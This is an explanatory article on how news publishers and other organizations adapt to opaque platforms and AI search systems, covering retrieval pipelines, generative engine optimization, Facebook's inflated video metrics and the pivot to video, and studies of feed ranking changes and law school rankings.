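# How organizations optimize for opaque AI systems they depend on

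## How organizations depend on feeds, search engines and AI assistants they cannot inspect

Many organizations reach the public through systems run by other companies, first social media feeds and search engines and, since the 2020s, AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that run these systems decide what people see there and keep secret much of how they select and rank material. The systems are opaque in the sense that the people they affect cannot inspect these rules. An organization that depends on such a system for its audience, income or reputation has to guess what the system favours from numbers such as views, clicks and rankings, and over time the guesses change what it publishes. This guessing also matters to AI developers, because they train and test their models partly on what these organizations publish and on how people react to it.

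### One article on its way to a reader

Suppose a local news site reports that the council will charge households £50 a year to collect garden waste, starting in April. The reporter attended the meeting and has the vote count. The site makes its money from advertising and subscriptions, so it needs people to visit.

When a news site posts a link on Facebook, Facebook's software ranks the post against everything else it could show each user, and may not show it at all. Afterwards the site gets some counts and little other information. The Tow Center's *The Platform Press* (2017), a study of American publishers from Columbia University's journalism school, drew on more than 70 interviews and found newsrooms producing more journalism than ever "without knowing who it is reaching or how". Many had also begun to publish inside the platforms. Facebook's Instant Articles, launched in 2015, loaded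 a story within Facebook and gave the publisher 70 percent of the revenue when Facebook sold the advertising. Publishers often learned about the feed from examples. At Facebook's developer conference in April 2016, the founder of BuzzFeed and Facebook's head of product showed media executives "what works" with a video of two BuzzFeed employees putting rubber bands around a watermelon until it burst, which 807,000 people watched live at the peak. The executives could tell that this video had worked, but not whether a video of a council meeting would.

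Search gives the site more information. A crawler (a program that collects web pages) fetches the article, and Google adds it to an index. When someone searches for "garden waste charge", the ranking software orders the matching pages. Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, reports how often the site's links appeared and how often people clicked them. The site's own server logs record the resulting visits, called referral traffic, but the site still cannot find out why the article ranked sixth.

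Now the same resident puts the question to AI search, which writes an answer drawn from several sources. Google has two versions of this. AI Overviews shows a summary within the search results, and AI Mode works as a conversation. Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026) that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion. The resident reads "£50 a year, from April" and may well close the tab. The answer may have linked to the news site, or it may have used the site's reporting and linked to someone else.

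According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), publishers tolerated and even encouraged search engines' copying of their pages because it brought visitors, but they have no comparable exchange with the providers of AI models.

### How an AI assistant comes to use a source

An AI assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. A source can affect the assistant's answers either through training, months earlier, or through a search the assistant runs while the user waits.

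**Training.** The developer gathers training data, much of it text from the web, and adjusts the model until it predicts well which word comes next. Any model already in service was trained before Monday's article appeared, but it may retain traces of the site's older coverage, usually without a link back. The site can check its server logs for crawlers that identify themselves, and it can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers not to take text for training. It is much harder to establish whether an article went into a training set because, as Sadeddine and colleagues note, developers do not usually share full details.

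Before answering, the system retrieves documents for the model to read. Google's guide for website owners describes a step called query fan-out, in which the model turns one question into several. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A website owner might write a page that answers the user's question but doesn't cover the ones the model generates.

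Commercial systems do not come with a wiring diagram, so a research copy is the easiest place to see the rest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built one on the standard design, with 171,003 web documents. They write the whole process as one formula:

A = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))

R takes the question q and retrieves candidates from the collection D, F reorders them, and G writes the answer A. The retriever cuts each page into passages. It then ranks the passages separately on their text, title, page summary, headings and machine-readable labels, by how well the words in each field match the question. It combines these rankings by adding up 1/(κ + rank) over all the fields for each passage, where κ is a fixed number.

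A small constant like κ can determine which pages are retrieved. With two fields, title and text, and κ set to 60, a common choice, a page that ranks 1st on its title and 100th on its text scores 1/61 + 1/160, or about 0.023. A page that ranks 20th on both scores higher, at 2/80, or 0.025. If κ is 10 instead, the first page scores much higher than the second. A news site facing a commercial system doesn't know the constant, its own ranks, or whether the system uses this formula at all. If the system doesn't retrieve its article, the site isn't notified and sees only that no links appeared.

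A slower model then reorders the candidate passages by reading each one together with the question and scoring how well they fit. Only the top few go forward. The site's operators cannot see this step either, so they cannot tell whether an article was never retrieved or was retrieved but ranked too low, and the two problems might need different fixes.

The model writes a reply using the question, the surviving passages and the provider's standing instructions. One sentence of the reply may combine facts from several sites. The news site can ask the same question and read the answer, but the resident may have received a different one.

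**Choosing citations.** An AI answer cites a source by naming it or linking to it. In the pipeline of Kim and colleagues, the model that writes the answer is also instructed to place the citations, so a link is weak evidence of where a fact came from. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a model may cite a page that merely cites the original, or make a source up. A national paper could therefore get the link for reporting that the local site did.

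*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google began adding clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console on 1 December 2026. Search Console shows these clicks alongside impressions, the number of times an AI feature showed a user a link to a site. Neither count includes answers that use a site's article without linking to it. Google groups users' questions by topic and withholds their exact wording to protect privacy.

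### Hidden rules, unverifiable figures and sudden changes

People call all of this "opaque", which runs together problems that need different remedies.

One reason organizations cannot inspect these systems is that the companies running them hide their selection rules. They have a decent reason to, because anyone who knew exactly what a ranking rewards could tailor content to it, and spammers would be the first to do so. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), faced this problem when it wrote rules for Google Search. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank by objective, non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and to explain how it ranks. Google asked to withhold the "proxy signals" behind its ranking scores and anything that could help people manipulate results. The CMA agreed that Google need not publish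 information that could lead to manipulation, or commercial information whose release might significantly harm Google's legitimate interests.

A site may also receive plenty of figures but be unable to check some of them. It can compare reported clicks with its own server logs, but it has no such record of impressions, because they happen on Google's pages. The totals also depend on counting rules. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, an AI answer that links to two of a site's pages adds one impression to the chart, while the table below it counts by page, so the totals can differ without any error.

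Claims about the web as a whole are even harder for outsiders to check. Google stated in December 2026 that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026), the publishing consultant Wilson-Beales looked at a handful of sites and found this untrue of most, but did not conclude that Google was wrong, because the sites were not a representative sample. An outsider can do little more than this to test the claim. Platforms' figures are sometimes wrong, as when Facebook for a time overstated how long people watched videos. Another UK rule, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, but those figures will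 still come from Google.

A site can learn by trial and error what ranks well, but a change to the ranking system can make that knowledge obsolete without notice. Publishers complained about this to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In the UK, Google must now give 30 business days' warning of a change that publishers can act on, such as a penalty for pages that hijack the browser's back button. It must give at least 15 business days' warning of a change that may shift rankings a lot but offers publishers no specific remedy. The CMA's example of such a change is BERT, a language model that Google added to Search in 2019 to interpret queries. Minor everyday adjustments need no notice, and sites outside the UK are not entitled to notice under these rules.

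### When the number becomes the target

The site cannot directly measure whether residents found the article and valued it, so it tracks a proxy metric, a number that stands in for what an organization cares about, as viewing time does for audience interest. The companies that run the systems also use proxies. No software measures relevance directly, so theirs measures matching words, links or clicks.

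Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. In a call centre, for example, short calls are a fair sign of good service before anyone pays attention to call length, because an agent who knows the answer finishes quickly. If the manager then ties a bonus to short calls, agents have a reason to shorten them in other ways, such as hanging up on difficult customers. The average call length falls, and the manager can no longer learn much about service from it.

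Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing content so that AI search and assistants use, cite or recommend it more often. It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which aims for a high place on the results page. Some GEO improves the content. If a news site corrects an error, updates a price after the local council changes it, or adds a vote count that no other site has, readers benefit even if AI systems don't use the page more often. Other GEO only makes the content more visible to AI systems without improving it. Google counts it as spam when a site creates a separate page for every variation of a question mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers. It also advises against planting fake "mentions" of a product around the web.

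Many cases fall in between. Suppose the news site moves "£50 a year, from April" from the sixth paragraph to the first. Newspapers have put the main fact first for generations, and it helps readers in a hurry. The move also gives a retrieval system a short passage that is easy to quote, which may leave the resident with no reason to visit the site. It seems better to judge the change by its effect on the reader than by the editor's motive, since an editor can make a helpful change for the sake of the score. Little is lost if the article is about a garden waste charge, but if it is about a disputed medical treatment, a flat answer in the first sentence can push the doubts down to where neither the model nor the reader reaches them.

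Google tells site owners that they do not need to write in a special way for AI search or break their pages into small pieces. This may well be right for Google, but Google also benefits when site owners stop trying to game its search. Because site owners cannot see Google's rules, they have to trust the advice or test it on their own pages.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output changes the data from which developers later build or judge the system. Here it would take four steps:

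1. **The system selects.** It shows some pages and passes over others, and the organizations see part of the result. The case of Facebook's video figures bears on this step, as do checks of how accurate and stable the figures on visibility in AI answers are.
2. **Organizations adapt.** They rewrite, restructure, publish more or publish less. The evidence is broadest here. It includes studies of earlier rankings, formal models, surveys and records from the period since AI answers arrived, experiments with rewritten pages, and simulations of many publishers adapting at once.
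3. **The adapted output becomes training data or an evaluation signal.** Crawlers collect the rewritten pages. Evaluation signals are the measurements that developers use to judge or correct a model, such as clicks, user ratings, or grades from an LLM judge (an LLM that rates texts or other models' answers). Research on what goes into training data, and on what raters and LLM judges reward, bears on this step.
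4. **Developers build the next system on it.** The relevant experiments train models on altered or machine-written text and measure the damage. The best-known form of damage is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models learn over and over from the output of earlier models.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Even if publishers rewrote everything they own, a developer could still filter out the rewritten text before training. A rewritten page can also reach an answer through retrieval, which requires no training, as soon as the index holds the new version.

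Organizations can also withdraw from these systems. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch in Search Console that removes a site from its AI features, but the site then loses all the traffic they send. Sadeddine and colleagues describe a worse way out, in which publishers lose so many visitors to AI answers that they cut quality or stop publishing, and the models run short of new material. If the news site closes, the council's votes may go unreported.

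## Facebook's faulty video figures and the publishers who moved to video

For about a year and a half, until September 2016, Facebook gave advertisers and publishers inflated figures for the average time people spent watching their videos. Around the same time, newsrooms that relied on Facebook for readers began laying off writers and hiring video producers, a shift the industry called the "pivot to video". Most of the well-known layoffs came after Facebook had corrected the figures, so the error is a weak explanation for them, although many people have blamed it. The error probably did make video look less risky than it was.

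Most of the detail about the error comes from LLE One v. Facebook, a class action that video advertisers filed in a California federal court in October 2016. The lead plaintiff, LLE One, is a social media marketing agency. The two sides settled before trial, so no court decided what Facebook knew or how much harm the error caused. The public knows Facebook's internal messages mainly through excerpts that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose.

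### How the average went wrong

Facebook started videos automatically, with the sound off, as people scrolled through the feed. It kept two counts, as Techdirt's *Facebook Video Metrics Crossed The Line* (2016) explained. A "play" was any start of a video, even one that a user scrolled straight past, and a "view" was a play that lasted at least three seconds. In May 2014 Facebook added an average, which it called "Average Duration of Video Viewed". It had a commercial reason to do so, because YouTube already offered advertisers a figure of this kind. Facebook defined its version like this:

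defined average = total watch time ÷ number of people who played the video

The number on the dashboard came from a different sum:

reported average = total watch time ÷ number of people who watched for 3 seconds or more

People who left within three seconds dropped out of the bottom of the fraction, but their seconds stayed in the top.

LLE One's *Fourth Amended Class Action Complaint* (2018) gives the example of four people who watch a video for 1, 2, 4 and 9 seconds. They watch for a total of 16 seconds, so the average is 4 seconds. Facebook's calculation removed the first two people from the count but kept their time, so it divided 16 by 2, and the dashboard would show an average of 8 seconds.

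Ignoring very short plays would have been reasonable. Scott Klein, an editor at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote on Twitter that it "seems defensible" because outliers distort averages, according to Fortune (2016). But the short plays then have to be excluded from both the total watch time and the number of plays. The two remaining people watched for a total of 13 seconds, an average of 6.5, so Facebook's figure of 8 was wrong whether or not short plays were counted.

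Because the two formulas share a numerator, the size of the error depends only on the share of people who stay for three seconds. If half of them stay, the reported average is twice the true one, and if one in ten stays, it is ten times the true one. The error was therefore largest for the videos that most people scrolled past. Suppose a news site posts a second video, and all four viewers watch it for 5 seconds. The dashboard correctly shows an average of 5. The first video's true average was only 4 seconds, but the dashboard shows 8, so the site makes more videos like the first. Knowing that Facebook's averages ran high would not have helped its editors much, because applying the same discount to both videos would leave them in the wrong order.

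The faulty formula could give an average longer than the video. If three people leave a ten-second clip after 2 seconds and one watches to the end, the total is 16 seconds but only one view is counted, so the "average" is 16 seconds. Facebook also used the average duration to calculate the average percentage of the video that people watched. Advertisers could not see the formula, but several asked Facebook in 2015 about percentages that looked far too high, some of them 100 percent, according to LLE One.

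### How large the error was and how long it lasted

Facebook told some advertisers in 2016 that it had overstated average viewing time by 60 to 80 percent. After reading internal documents, the plaintiffs alleged that the overstatement was 150 to 900 percent. They cited two cases that Facebook had used internally to summarize the problem, and described them as typical. In one, Facebook had reported an average of 2.0 seconds as 17.5 seconds.

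The formula gives the share of people who must have stayed for three seconds in each case:

| Claim | Overstatement | Share who stayed at least 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, to some advertisers in 2016 | 60–80% | 56–63% |
| LLE One, alleged in 2018 | 150–900% | 10–40% |
| Internal example, 2.0 shown as 17.5 seconds | 775% | 11% |
| Internal example, 2.4 shown as 17.3 seconds | 621% | 14% |

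No court decided which of the two ranges was right. They could both be right for different sets of videos, since the error varied so much with the audience, but in that case Facebook told advertisers only the lower range. Both ranges also come from a dispute about advertisements. The error may have been smaller for publishers' own videos, which went partly to people who had chosen to follow the publisher and who may have been slower to scroll away.

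The complaint dated the error from May 2014, when Facebook launched the metric, to September 2016. In LLE One's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019), the plaintiffs moved the start to February 2015, explaining that they had shortened the period to match what they found in Facebook's records. The revised period is about a year and a half, shorter than the two years or more given in early press reports.

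### The advertisers' allegations and Facebook's defence

In 2018, the plaintiffs added a claim of fraud based on what they had found in Facebook's records. They alleged that in January 2015 Facebook discovered it had been overstating the same two metrics by 40 percent because of an unrelated mistake. Staff worried that a sudden drop "might hurt user trust", they said, so the company phased in the correction slowly enough that advertisers would not notice.

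According to the complaint, a Facebook engineer wrote an internal response in July 2015 to an advertiser's question about the strange percentages. The engineer described the error exactly, recalling a colleague's mention that the average divided total watch time, including shorter plays, by only the number of views longer than three seconds. Nothing happened until June 2016, when an engineering manager returned to the advertisers' complaints and remarked that "somehow there was no progress on the task". By September 2016, the team responsible for investigating such errors had two engineers.

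The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook kept reporting the wrong figures for several more months while it prepared a "no PR" plan. The alleged plan was to replace the old metric with a correct one called "Average Watch Time", to "obfuscate the fact that we screwed up the math". In August 2016, Facebook privately told a few large advertisers that it had "recently discovered a discrepancy" and posted a notice in its online help pages for advertisers. Everyone else learned of the error from the Wall Street Journal on 22 September.

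Facebook, by contrast, said it had renamed the metric to "make it clearer what we measure", according to Newser's *Facebook*. The advertising agency Publicis did not accept that explanation. David Fischer, the vice president responsible for advertising, wrote that Facebook had found the error about a month earlier and fixed it at once. When the fraud claim became public, a spokeswoman said it was "false" to suggest that Facebook had tried to hide the problem, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*. In court, Facebook argued that it had made an innocent mistake, that some advertisers had probably never looked at the two metrics, and that nobody had overpaid because it did not use them to set prices. The plaintiffs replied that advertisers will pay more for a video that seems to hold people's attention.

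The messages are hard to reconcile with Fischer's "about a month" if the plaintiffs quoted them fairly. But an engineer's recollection in one internal message doesn't show that the company knew its main average was wrong, and a team of two could plausibly have lost track of the problem. The plaintiffs' documents also suggest that publishers had noticed something. In a list of lessons from the episode, Facebook staff wrote that they should take "publishers/advertisers' reports" more seriously.

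LLE One and Facebook's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2019) ended the case, with Facebook paying $40 million and denying all wrongdoing. The plaintiffs estimated that this was up to 40 percent of what they could realistically have won at trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020) put the size of the class at over one million advertisers and awarded their lawyers $12 million in fees. After fees and other costs, roughly $27 million remained, or less than $27 per advertiser on average. Publishers could share in the money only if they had bought video advertising from Facebook, and journalists who had lost their jobs got nothing.

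LLE One, which was suing Facebook for fraud, told the court that it had kept buying video ads from the company after the error became public and that it intended to continue. It still needed access to Facebook's users.

Advertisers had long objected to platforms that "mark their own homework", as one Unilever executive put it. In early 2017, Facebook agreed to let the Media Rating Council, an industry body, audit its advertising metrics. According to LLE One, Facebook had admitted 12 errors by November of that year, several of them in figures that publishers used, such as the reach of their posts and the time people spent on Instant Articles. LinkedIn was also sued over its advertising figures, and a federal judge approved a class settlement in van Keulen (2025), *In Re LinkedIn Advertising Metrics Litigation*.

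### What the publishers did

Global Journalist's *Did Facebook's "pivoted to video" cause publishers to face plant?* (2020) dates the pivot to video from 2015 to 2018. Digiday's *Side effect of the pivot to video* (2017) traces the accompanying layoffs to the spring of 2016, when the news site Mashable cut editorial staff to concentrate on video. Bleacher Report, a sports site, laid off about 50 people in February 2017 as it moved towards original video and other more polished content. That summer, MTV News, Mic, Fox Sports, Vocativ and Vice Sports laid off writers. Vocativ cut its whole newsroom, according to Quartz's *Publishers are desperately pivoting to video*.

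It is hard to say how common this was. *33 percent of European publishers report layoffs*, by the trade publication Digiday, is based on a survey of 85 executives at its publishing conferences. A third of the European publishers had laid off staff to support a move to video or planned to, compared with 16 percent of the American ones. The headline slightly overstates the result, because some of that third had only planned layoffs. The sample was also small and limited to conference attendees. If half of the 85 were European, a third of them would be about 14 executives.

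Traffic to the publishers' own websites fell steeply. Mic went from 17.5 million visitors in August 2016 to 6.6 million a year later, according to the measurement firm comScore. Vocativ went from 4 million visitors in August 2016 to 175,000 in July 2017, and by the following month comScore could no longer detect it. Fox Sports lost 88 percent of its web traffic, according to Front Office Sports' *A Pivot Back From Video Feels Unlikely for Sports Media in 2019*.

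Columbia Journalism Review took Digiday's figures to mean that publishers had lost most of their audience within a year by switching to video. Digiday was more careful, noting that most of these companies were already in trouble before they laid off staff. Mic's figures over a longer period support this. Pulse reported that Mic's comScore audience peaked at nearly 21.5 million in December 2015 and had fallen to 11 million by June 2017. It reached 6.6 million that August. About 70 percent of the fall had therefore happened by June, so the summer's layoffs can account for only a minority of it.

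Mic also disputed the measure. Its president, Jonathan Carson, said that comScore captured about 10 percent of its real audience, because Mic had halved the number of text posts meant to draw people to its site and now published mostly on social networks. He claimed that Mic reached more than 70 million people, according to WARC, which covers advertising. The two numbers are consistent, since 6.6 million is a little under a tenth of 70 million. But Mic had to rely on the platforms' own figures to count most of those people, and Facebook had admitted less than a year earlier that several of its figures were wrong.

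The evidence from social networks is mixed. Digiday found that people interacted with Vocativ's and Fox Sports' Facebook posts about as often after the layoffs as before. Putterman (2017) relayed a report that Fox Sports was losing video impressions as well as page views.

Some publishers were struggling with video before Facebook changed its feed. According to Digiday, Mashable, once valued at over $300 million, was reportedly sold for $50 million, and BuzzFeed and Vice announced soon afterwards that they would miss their revenue targets. On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that it would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. Nieman Lab's *Happy birthday, Facebook!* (2019) notes that many publishers' traffic from Facebook had already been falling for some time, and that it now fell further.

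Vox Media laid off 50 people in 2018, mostly from its social video team. Its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, told staff that these videos "won't be viable audience or revenue growth drivers", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook's bogus video claims just cost it $40 million*. Publishers were now laying off the people they had hired to make social videos too. Many outlets went back to text when the expected profits failed to appear, according to Mother Jones' *Monsters of the 2010s*. Fox Sports' website, however, still carried only video going into 2019.

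### Whether the wrong number caused the layoffs

When the fraud allegations became public in October 2018, publishing executives resumed arguing about who was to blame for the bet on video, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Are Facebook's Bad Metrics to Blame for 'Pivot to Video'?* (2018). Meyer quoted a tweet claiming that Facebook's false statistics had directly caused 90 percent of media organizations to fire writers. Digiday's survey doesn't support a figure close to 90 percent, but a weaker version of the claim is worth considering.

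Publishers did receive the wrong average, Fortune (2016) reported in December of that year. Many of them used Facebook's video data to help decide what kinds of content to post, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Jackson (2016). In Digiday's *Facebook's metrics blunder causes publishers to fret, too*, Mark Frankel, then head of social media at BBC News, discussed some of Facebook's later errors. He said that decisions about budgets and where to put teams could change if the BBC could not trust Facebook's measures of success.

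According to an account that Low (2018) reposted, Mark Zuckerberg and other Facebook executives went around the world in 2015 saying that video was the future and citing statistics on how long people stopped to watch. In June 2016, before the error was corrected, Facebook's Nicola Mendelsohn told a London conference that text was declining every year and that the platform would probably be all video within five years. Nieman Lab (2019) argued that publishers cut staff because they trusted Facebook's data more than their own. The mistake was understandable, because a publisher's own server logs don't record what people do with a video inside Facebook.

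The wrong average could also affect a publisher's income more directly. Brands paid some publishers to make videos and get them in front of Facebook users. indi.ca's *How Facebook Video Almost Killed Us*, written by someone who ran such a business, asks why a brand would pay for a publisher's creativity if people watch for only a few seconds. Brands were less likely to ask that while the dashboard showed 17 seconds instead of 2.

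The biggest difficulty for this argument is the timing. Facebook admitted the error in September 2016, and the layoffs at Mic, Vocativ, MTV News, Fox Sports and Vice Sports came the following summer. Some later accounts obscure this gap, such as the Los Angeles Times column, which dates the false estimates to 2016 and 2017. That would make them overlap with the layoffs, but according to the court filings, they ended in September 2016. The dates do not rule out the error as a cause, because executives may well have formed their opinion of video in 2015 and acted on it in 2017, but by then the error had been public for most of a year.

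The error affected the average duration and the percentage calculated from it, but not the count of views. A publisher that wanted to know whether video had an audience would probably have looked at the count first. Frankel, Bankoff and Carson talked about success measures, revenue and reach, and none of them named average duration as the reason for a decision.

The view count had a different weakness, which correct arithmetic would not have fixed. Facebook decided how many videos people saw. In June 2014 it announced that it would show more video to users it thought liked video. Nieman Lab called this putting a thumb on the scale, while Facebook maintained that it was following its users' wishes. When views rose, a publisher could not tell how much of the rise came from people wanting video and how much came from Facebook showing them more of it. Automatic playback would also have added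 to the count. Some evidence suggests that demand was weaker than it looked. The Wall Street Journal later reported that more video in the feed may have reduced people's engagement, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Will Facebook changes leave news media out in the cold* recalled. I think even an accurate view count could have misled publishers more than the faulty average did.

Publishers also had a financial reason to move to video, whatever the metrics showed. An ad buyer told Digiday that large publishers charged $12 to $20 for a thousand showings of a video ad and $2 to $6 for an ordinary display ad. At the midpoints, $16 and $4, a site that switched entirely to video ads could show a quarter as many and earn the same, so even a site that lost 60 percent of its visitors might earn more. This calculation leaves out the cost of making the videos and the fact that a text page can carry several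 ads at once, but it shows why a struggling company might accept a smaller audience. However, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook, Corporate Bad Actor*, it was very hard to get enough people to watch news video.

Facebook also paid some publishers directly. After it opened live video to ordinary users in December 2015, it gave news organizations and others millions of dollars to produce a quota of live videos each day or week. This gave publishers a reason to make video whether or not they believed Facebook's viewing figures. One editor, who spoke to Digiday anonymously, had been "happy to play the game by Facebook's rules" as long as it worked. Publishers also had a lot to lose by refusing, since Facebook supplied over 40 percent of their referral traffic, according to an estimate cited by Quartz.

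Publishers responded differently to the same figures. Vox Media and BuzzFeed expanded their video teams without cutting writers in 2016 and 2017, and their web traffic held steady. According to Digiday, they could do this because they had the money for both video and writers. This suggests that the figures and other incentives influenced how much video a company made, while its finances had more to do with whether writers lost their jobs. The Week's *The great digital media culling of 2017* (2017) described "pivot to video" as a euphemism for firing writers to chase advertising money. For some companies, the phrase may also have been a more hopeful way to announce cuts that were coming anyway.

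Publishers had evidence from outside Facebook that could have made them hesitate. In 2016 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that people who avoided news video found reading quicker and more convenient, and disliked the ads that ran before the videos. The Los Angeles Times column blames publishers as well as Facebook because this evidence was available. It also suggests that a few viral clips, such as the exploding watermelon, had made video look more popular than it was.

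Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab went through the court documents for *Did Facebook's faulty data push news publishers to make terrible decisions* (2018) but did not quantify the damage either. In a passage that Pixel Envy's *Lawsuit Alleges Facebook Inflated Video Ad Viewing Times for Over a Year* quotes, Owen wrote that it was impossible to say whether media executives truly believed in news video, but had no doubt that many publishers had laid off writers because of what they believed about it.

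This case can't show how many jobs were lost because of the wrong average. Estimating that would require comparing these publishers with similar ones who had seen the correct average, but Facebook used the same formula for everyone. The error also overlapped with the payments, the high ad prices and the ranking preference, so their effects are nearly impossible to separate. The case is better evidence of how a platform's errors get corrected. People outside Facebook noticed impossible-looking numbers and reported them in 2015, and by the plaintiffs' account they waited more than a year for a fix because only Facebook could check the calculation. To measure how much publishers change in response to a platform, researchers need an event that affected some publishers more than others, and several have used changes to Facebook's feed.

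## Studies of organizations adapting to earlier rankings and algorithms

Two changes Facebook made to its feed in the winter of 2017–18 allow a better test than the pivot to video did. On 18 December it began to demote "engagement bait", its name for posts that goad people into liking, sharing or voting. Six weeks later it shifted the feed towards posts from friends and family, as it had announced on 11 January. Twitter made no such changes at the time, so researchers could use it to estimate how many readers news sites would have had without Facebook's changes.

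Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared monthly visits from Facebook and Twitter to 136 news sites. They divided the change in visits from Facebook by the change in visits from Twitter. If visits from Facebook fell by 20 percent while visits from Twitter fell by 10 percent, the ratio would be 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and they would attribute an 11 percent loss to the change Facebook made. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

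After Facebook demoted engagement bait, the ratio was 0.86, a loss of 14 percent. Most of the loss was among the newest quarter of the sites, whose visits from Facebook fell by roughly 37 percent on the study's estimates, while the oldest sites had no measurable loss. Chiou and Tucker suggest that young sites had relied more on bait because they had fewer loyal readers. Sites with above-average scores for search engine optimization were back to their earlier level in January, but the rest were not. The publishers who were best at adapting seem to have done so, but Chiou and Tucker did not examine the posts. The sites that recovered quickly may have written better posts or found a new trick.

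The 14 percent estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When Chiou and Tucker compared October with November, before Facebook had changed anything, the same calculation gave a drop of about 20 percent. They treat that drop as noise because it was not statistically significant, but noise of that size could also produce the main result. They also counted all of December as "after", although Facebook's new rule covered only the last two weeks.

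Chiou and Tucker detected no effect of Facebook's friends-and-family change on the average site, but publishers remember it as the disaster. LittleThings, a site that published feel-good stories for women, shut down in February 2018 and said it had lost 75 percent of its unpaid traffic from Facebook. The study could easily have missed a moderate or slow loss, because its margin of error runs from a loss of 19 percent to a gain of 14 percent and it had only two months of data after the change.

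Publishers may also have differed widely from the average. For *Facebook Friends?*, researchers at Harvard's Shorenstein Center collected web traffic records from eight nonprofit news organizations, including ProPublica and The Marshall Project, for the three months before and after January 2018. Three lost about 30 percent of their visitors from Facebook, two lost about 10 percent, and the other three gained, one by 54 percent. The researchers speculated that readers, rather than the organizations' own pages, posted most of the links to these stories, so the new rule would have helped. They also thought that small nonprofits might have been less equipped to game the old rule and so had less to lose. Both ideas are guesses, because the study covered only eight organizations and had no comparison group. The organization that gained 54 percent was getting more visitors from every source at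 the time, so its gain may have had nothing to do with the new rule.

### Outlets that kept posting as their audience shrank

A larger and longer change began in February 2021, when Facebook started testing a lower ranking for news and political posts. It had extended the lower ranking to users worldwide by July 2022, and its parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it was ending the policy.

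For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news outlets from 2016 to early 2025. They compared these with about 396,000 posts by 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Chipotle and the National Football League. They used reactions, such as likes, as a proxy for how many people saw a post.

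Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to the average news post fell by about 78 percent, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by 78 percent. If a news post and a Walmart post had drawn the same number of reactions at the start, the news post would have drawn about an eighth as many as the Walmart post at the end.

The strongest evidence is the comparison between the two groups. They had risen and fallen roughly together before 2021, so it is reasonable to suppose that they would have continued to. Talaga and colleagues also matched the sharpest drops, in April 2022 and June 2023, to Facebook's announcements. This is weaker evidence because they had found 399 announcements in about nine years, or one every eight days, so almost any drop would fall close to one. The recovery is more persuasive. Average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193 at around the time the policy ended.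 The best estimate is that the rise began on 9 December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, although the margin of error includes the announcement date.

The study's main weakness is that it uses reactions as a proxy for views. Talaga and colleagues checked reactions against view counts where they had them, but people can see a news post without reacting. If Americans had grown tired of arguing about politics on Facebook, reactions would have fallen further than views. They partly answer this objection by reporting that traffic to a subset of the same outlets' websites held fairly steady and that the share of Americans who got news on Facebook rose from 28 to 32 percent.

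The outlets did not post less as reactions fell. Talaga and colleagues describe the number of posts as stable in one passage and increasing in another. From week to week, the number of posts was almost uncorrelated with the number of reactions.

This could be a sign of lock-in, where an organization stays with a system because it would lose too much by leaving. An outlet that stopped posting would have lost its remaining 22 reactions on top of the 78 already gone, and it would have missed the recovery in 2025. But posting a link to a finished story takes very little effort, and an outlet that barely cared about Facebook might have kept doing it out of habit. Post counts can't show whether an outlet kept posting because it was locked in or out of habit. They also leave out what the posts contained and how many people an outlet paid to write them.

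Interviews fill part of this gap. In early 2019, a year after the friends-and-family change, people at 27 news organizations told the Tow Center for Digital Journalism that "the scale game is over". Publishers were putting their effort into paywalls, memberships, newsletters and events, and some regretted having neglected their regular readers. They still used the platforms, but mainly to find potential subscribers. The Tow Center called a complete break "an impossible scenario". Publishers that depended on advertising had the least room to change and were still trying to maximize clicks. If the 40 outlets behaved the same way after 2021, they had to keep a presence on Facebook but could move their money and staff elsewhere, and the number of posts would show only that they had kept a presence.

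### Law schools and a published formula

American law schools had an advantage over publishers because they could see how they were scored. The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks them every year and publishes each factor and its weight. In the 2000s, opinion surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40 percent of the score. The rest came from figures such as students' entrance test scores, graduates' employment and the school's spending.

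The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying how rankings affected the schools. They conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, admissions officers, students and others, and looked at the schools' statistics and publicity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them.

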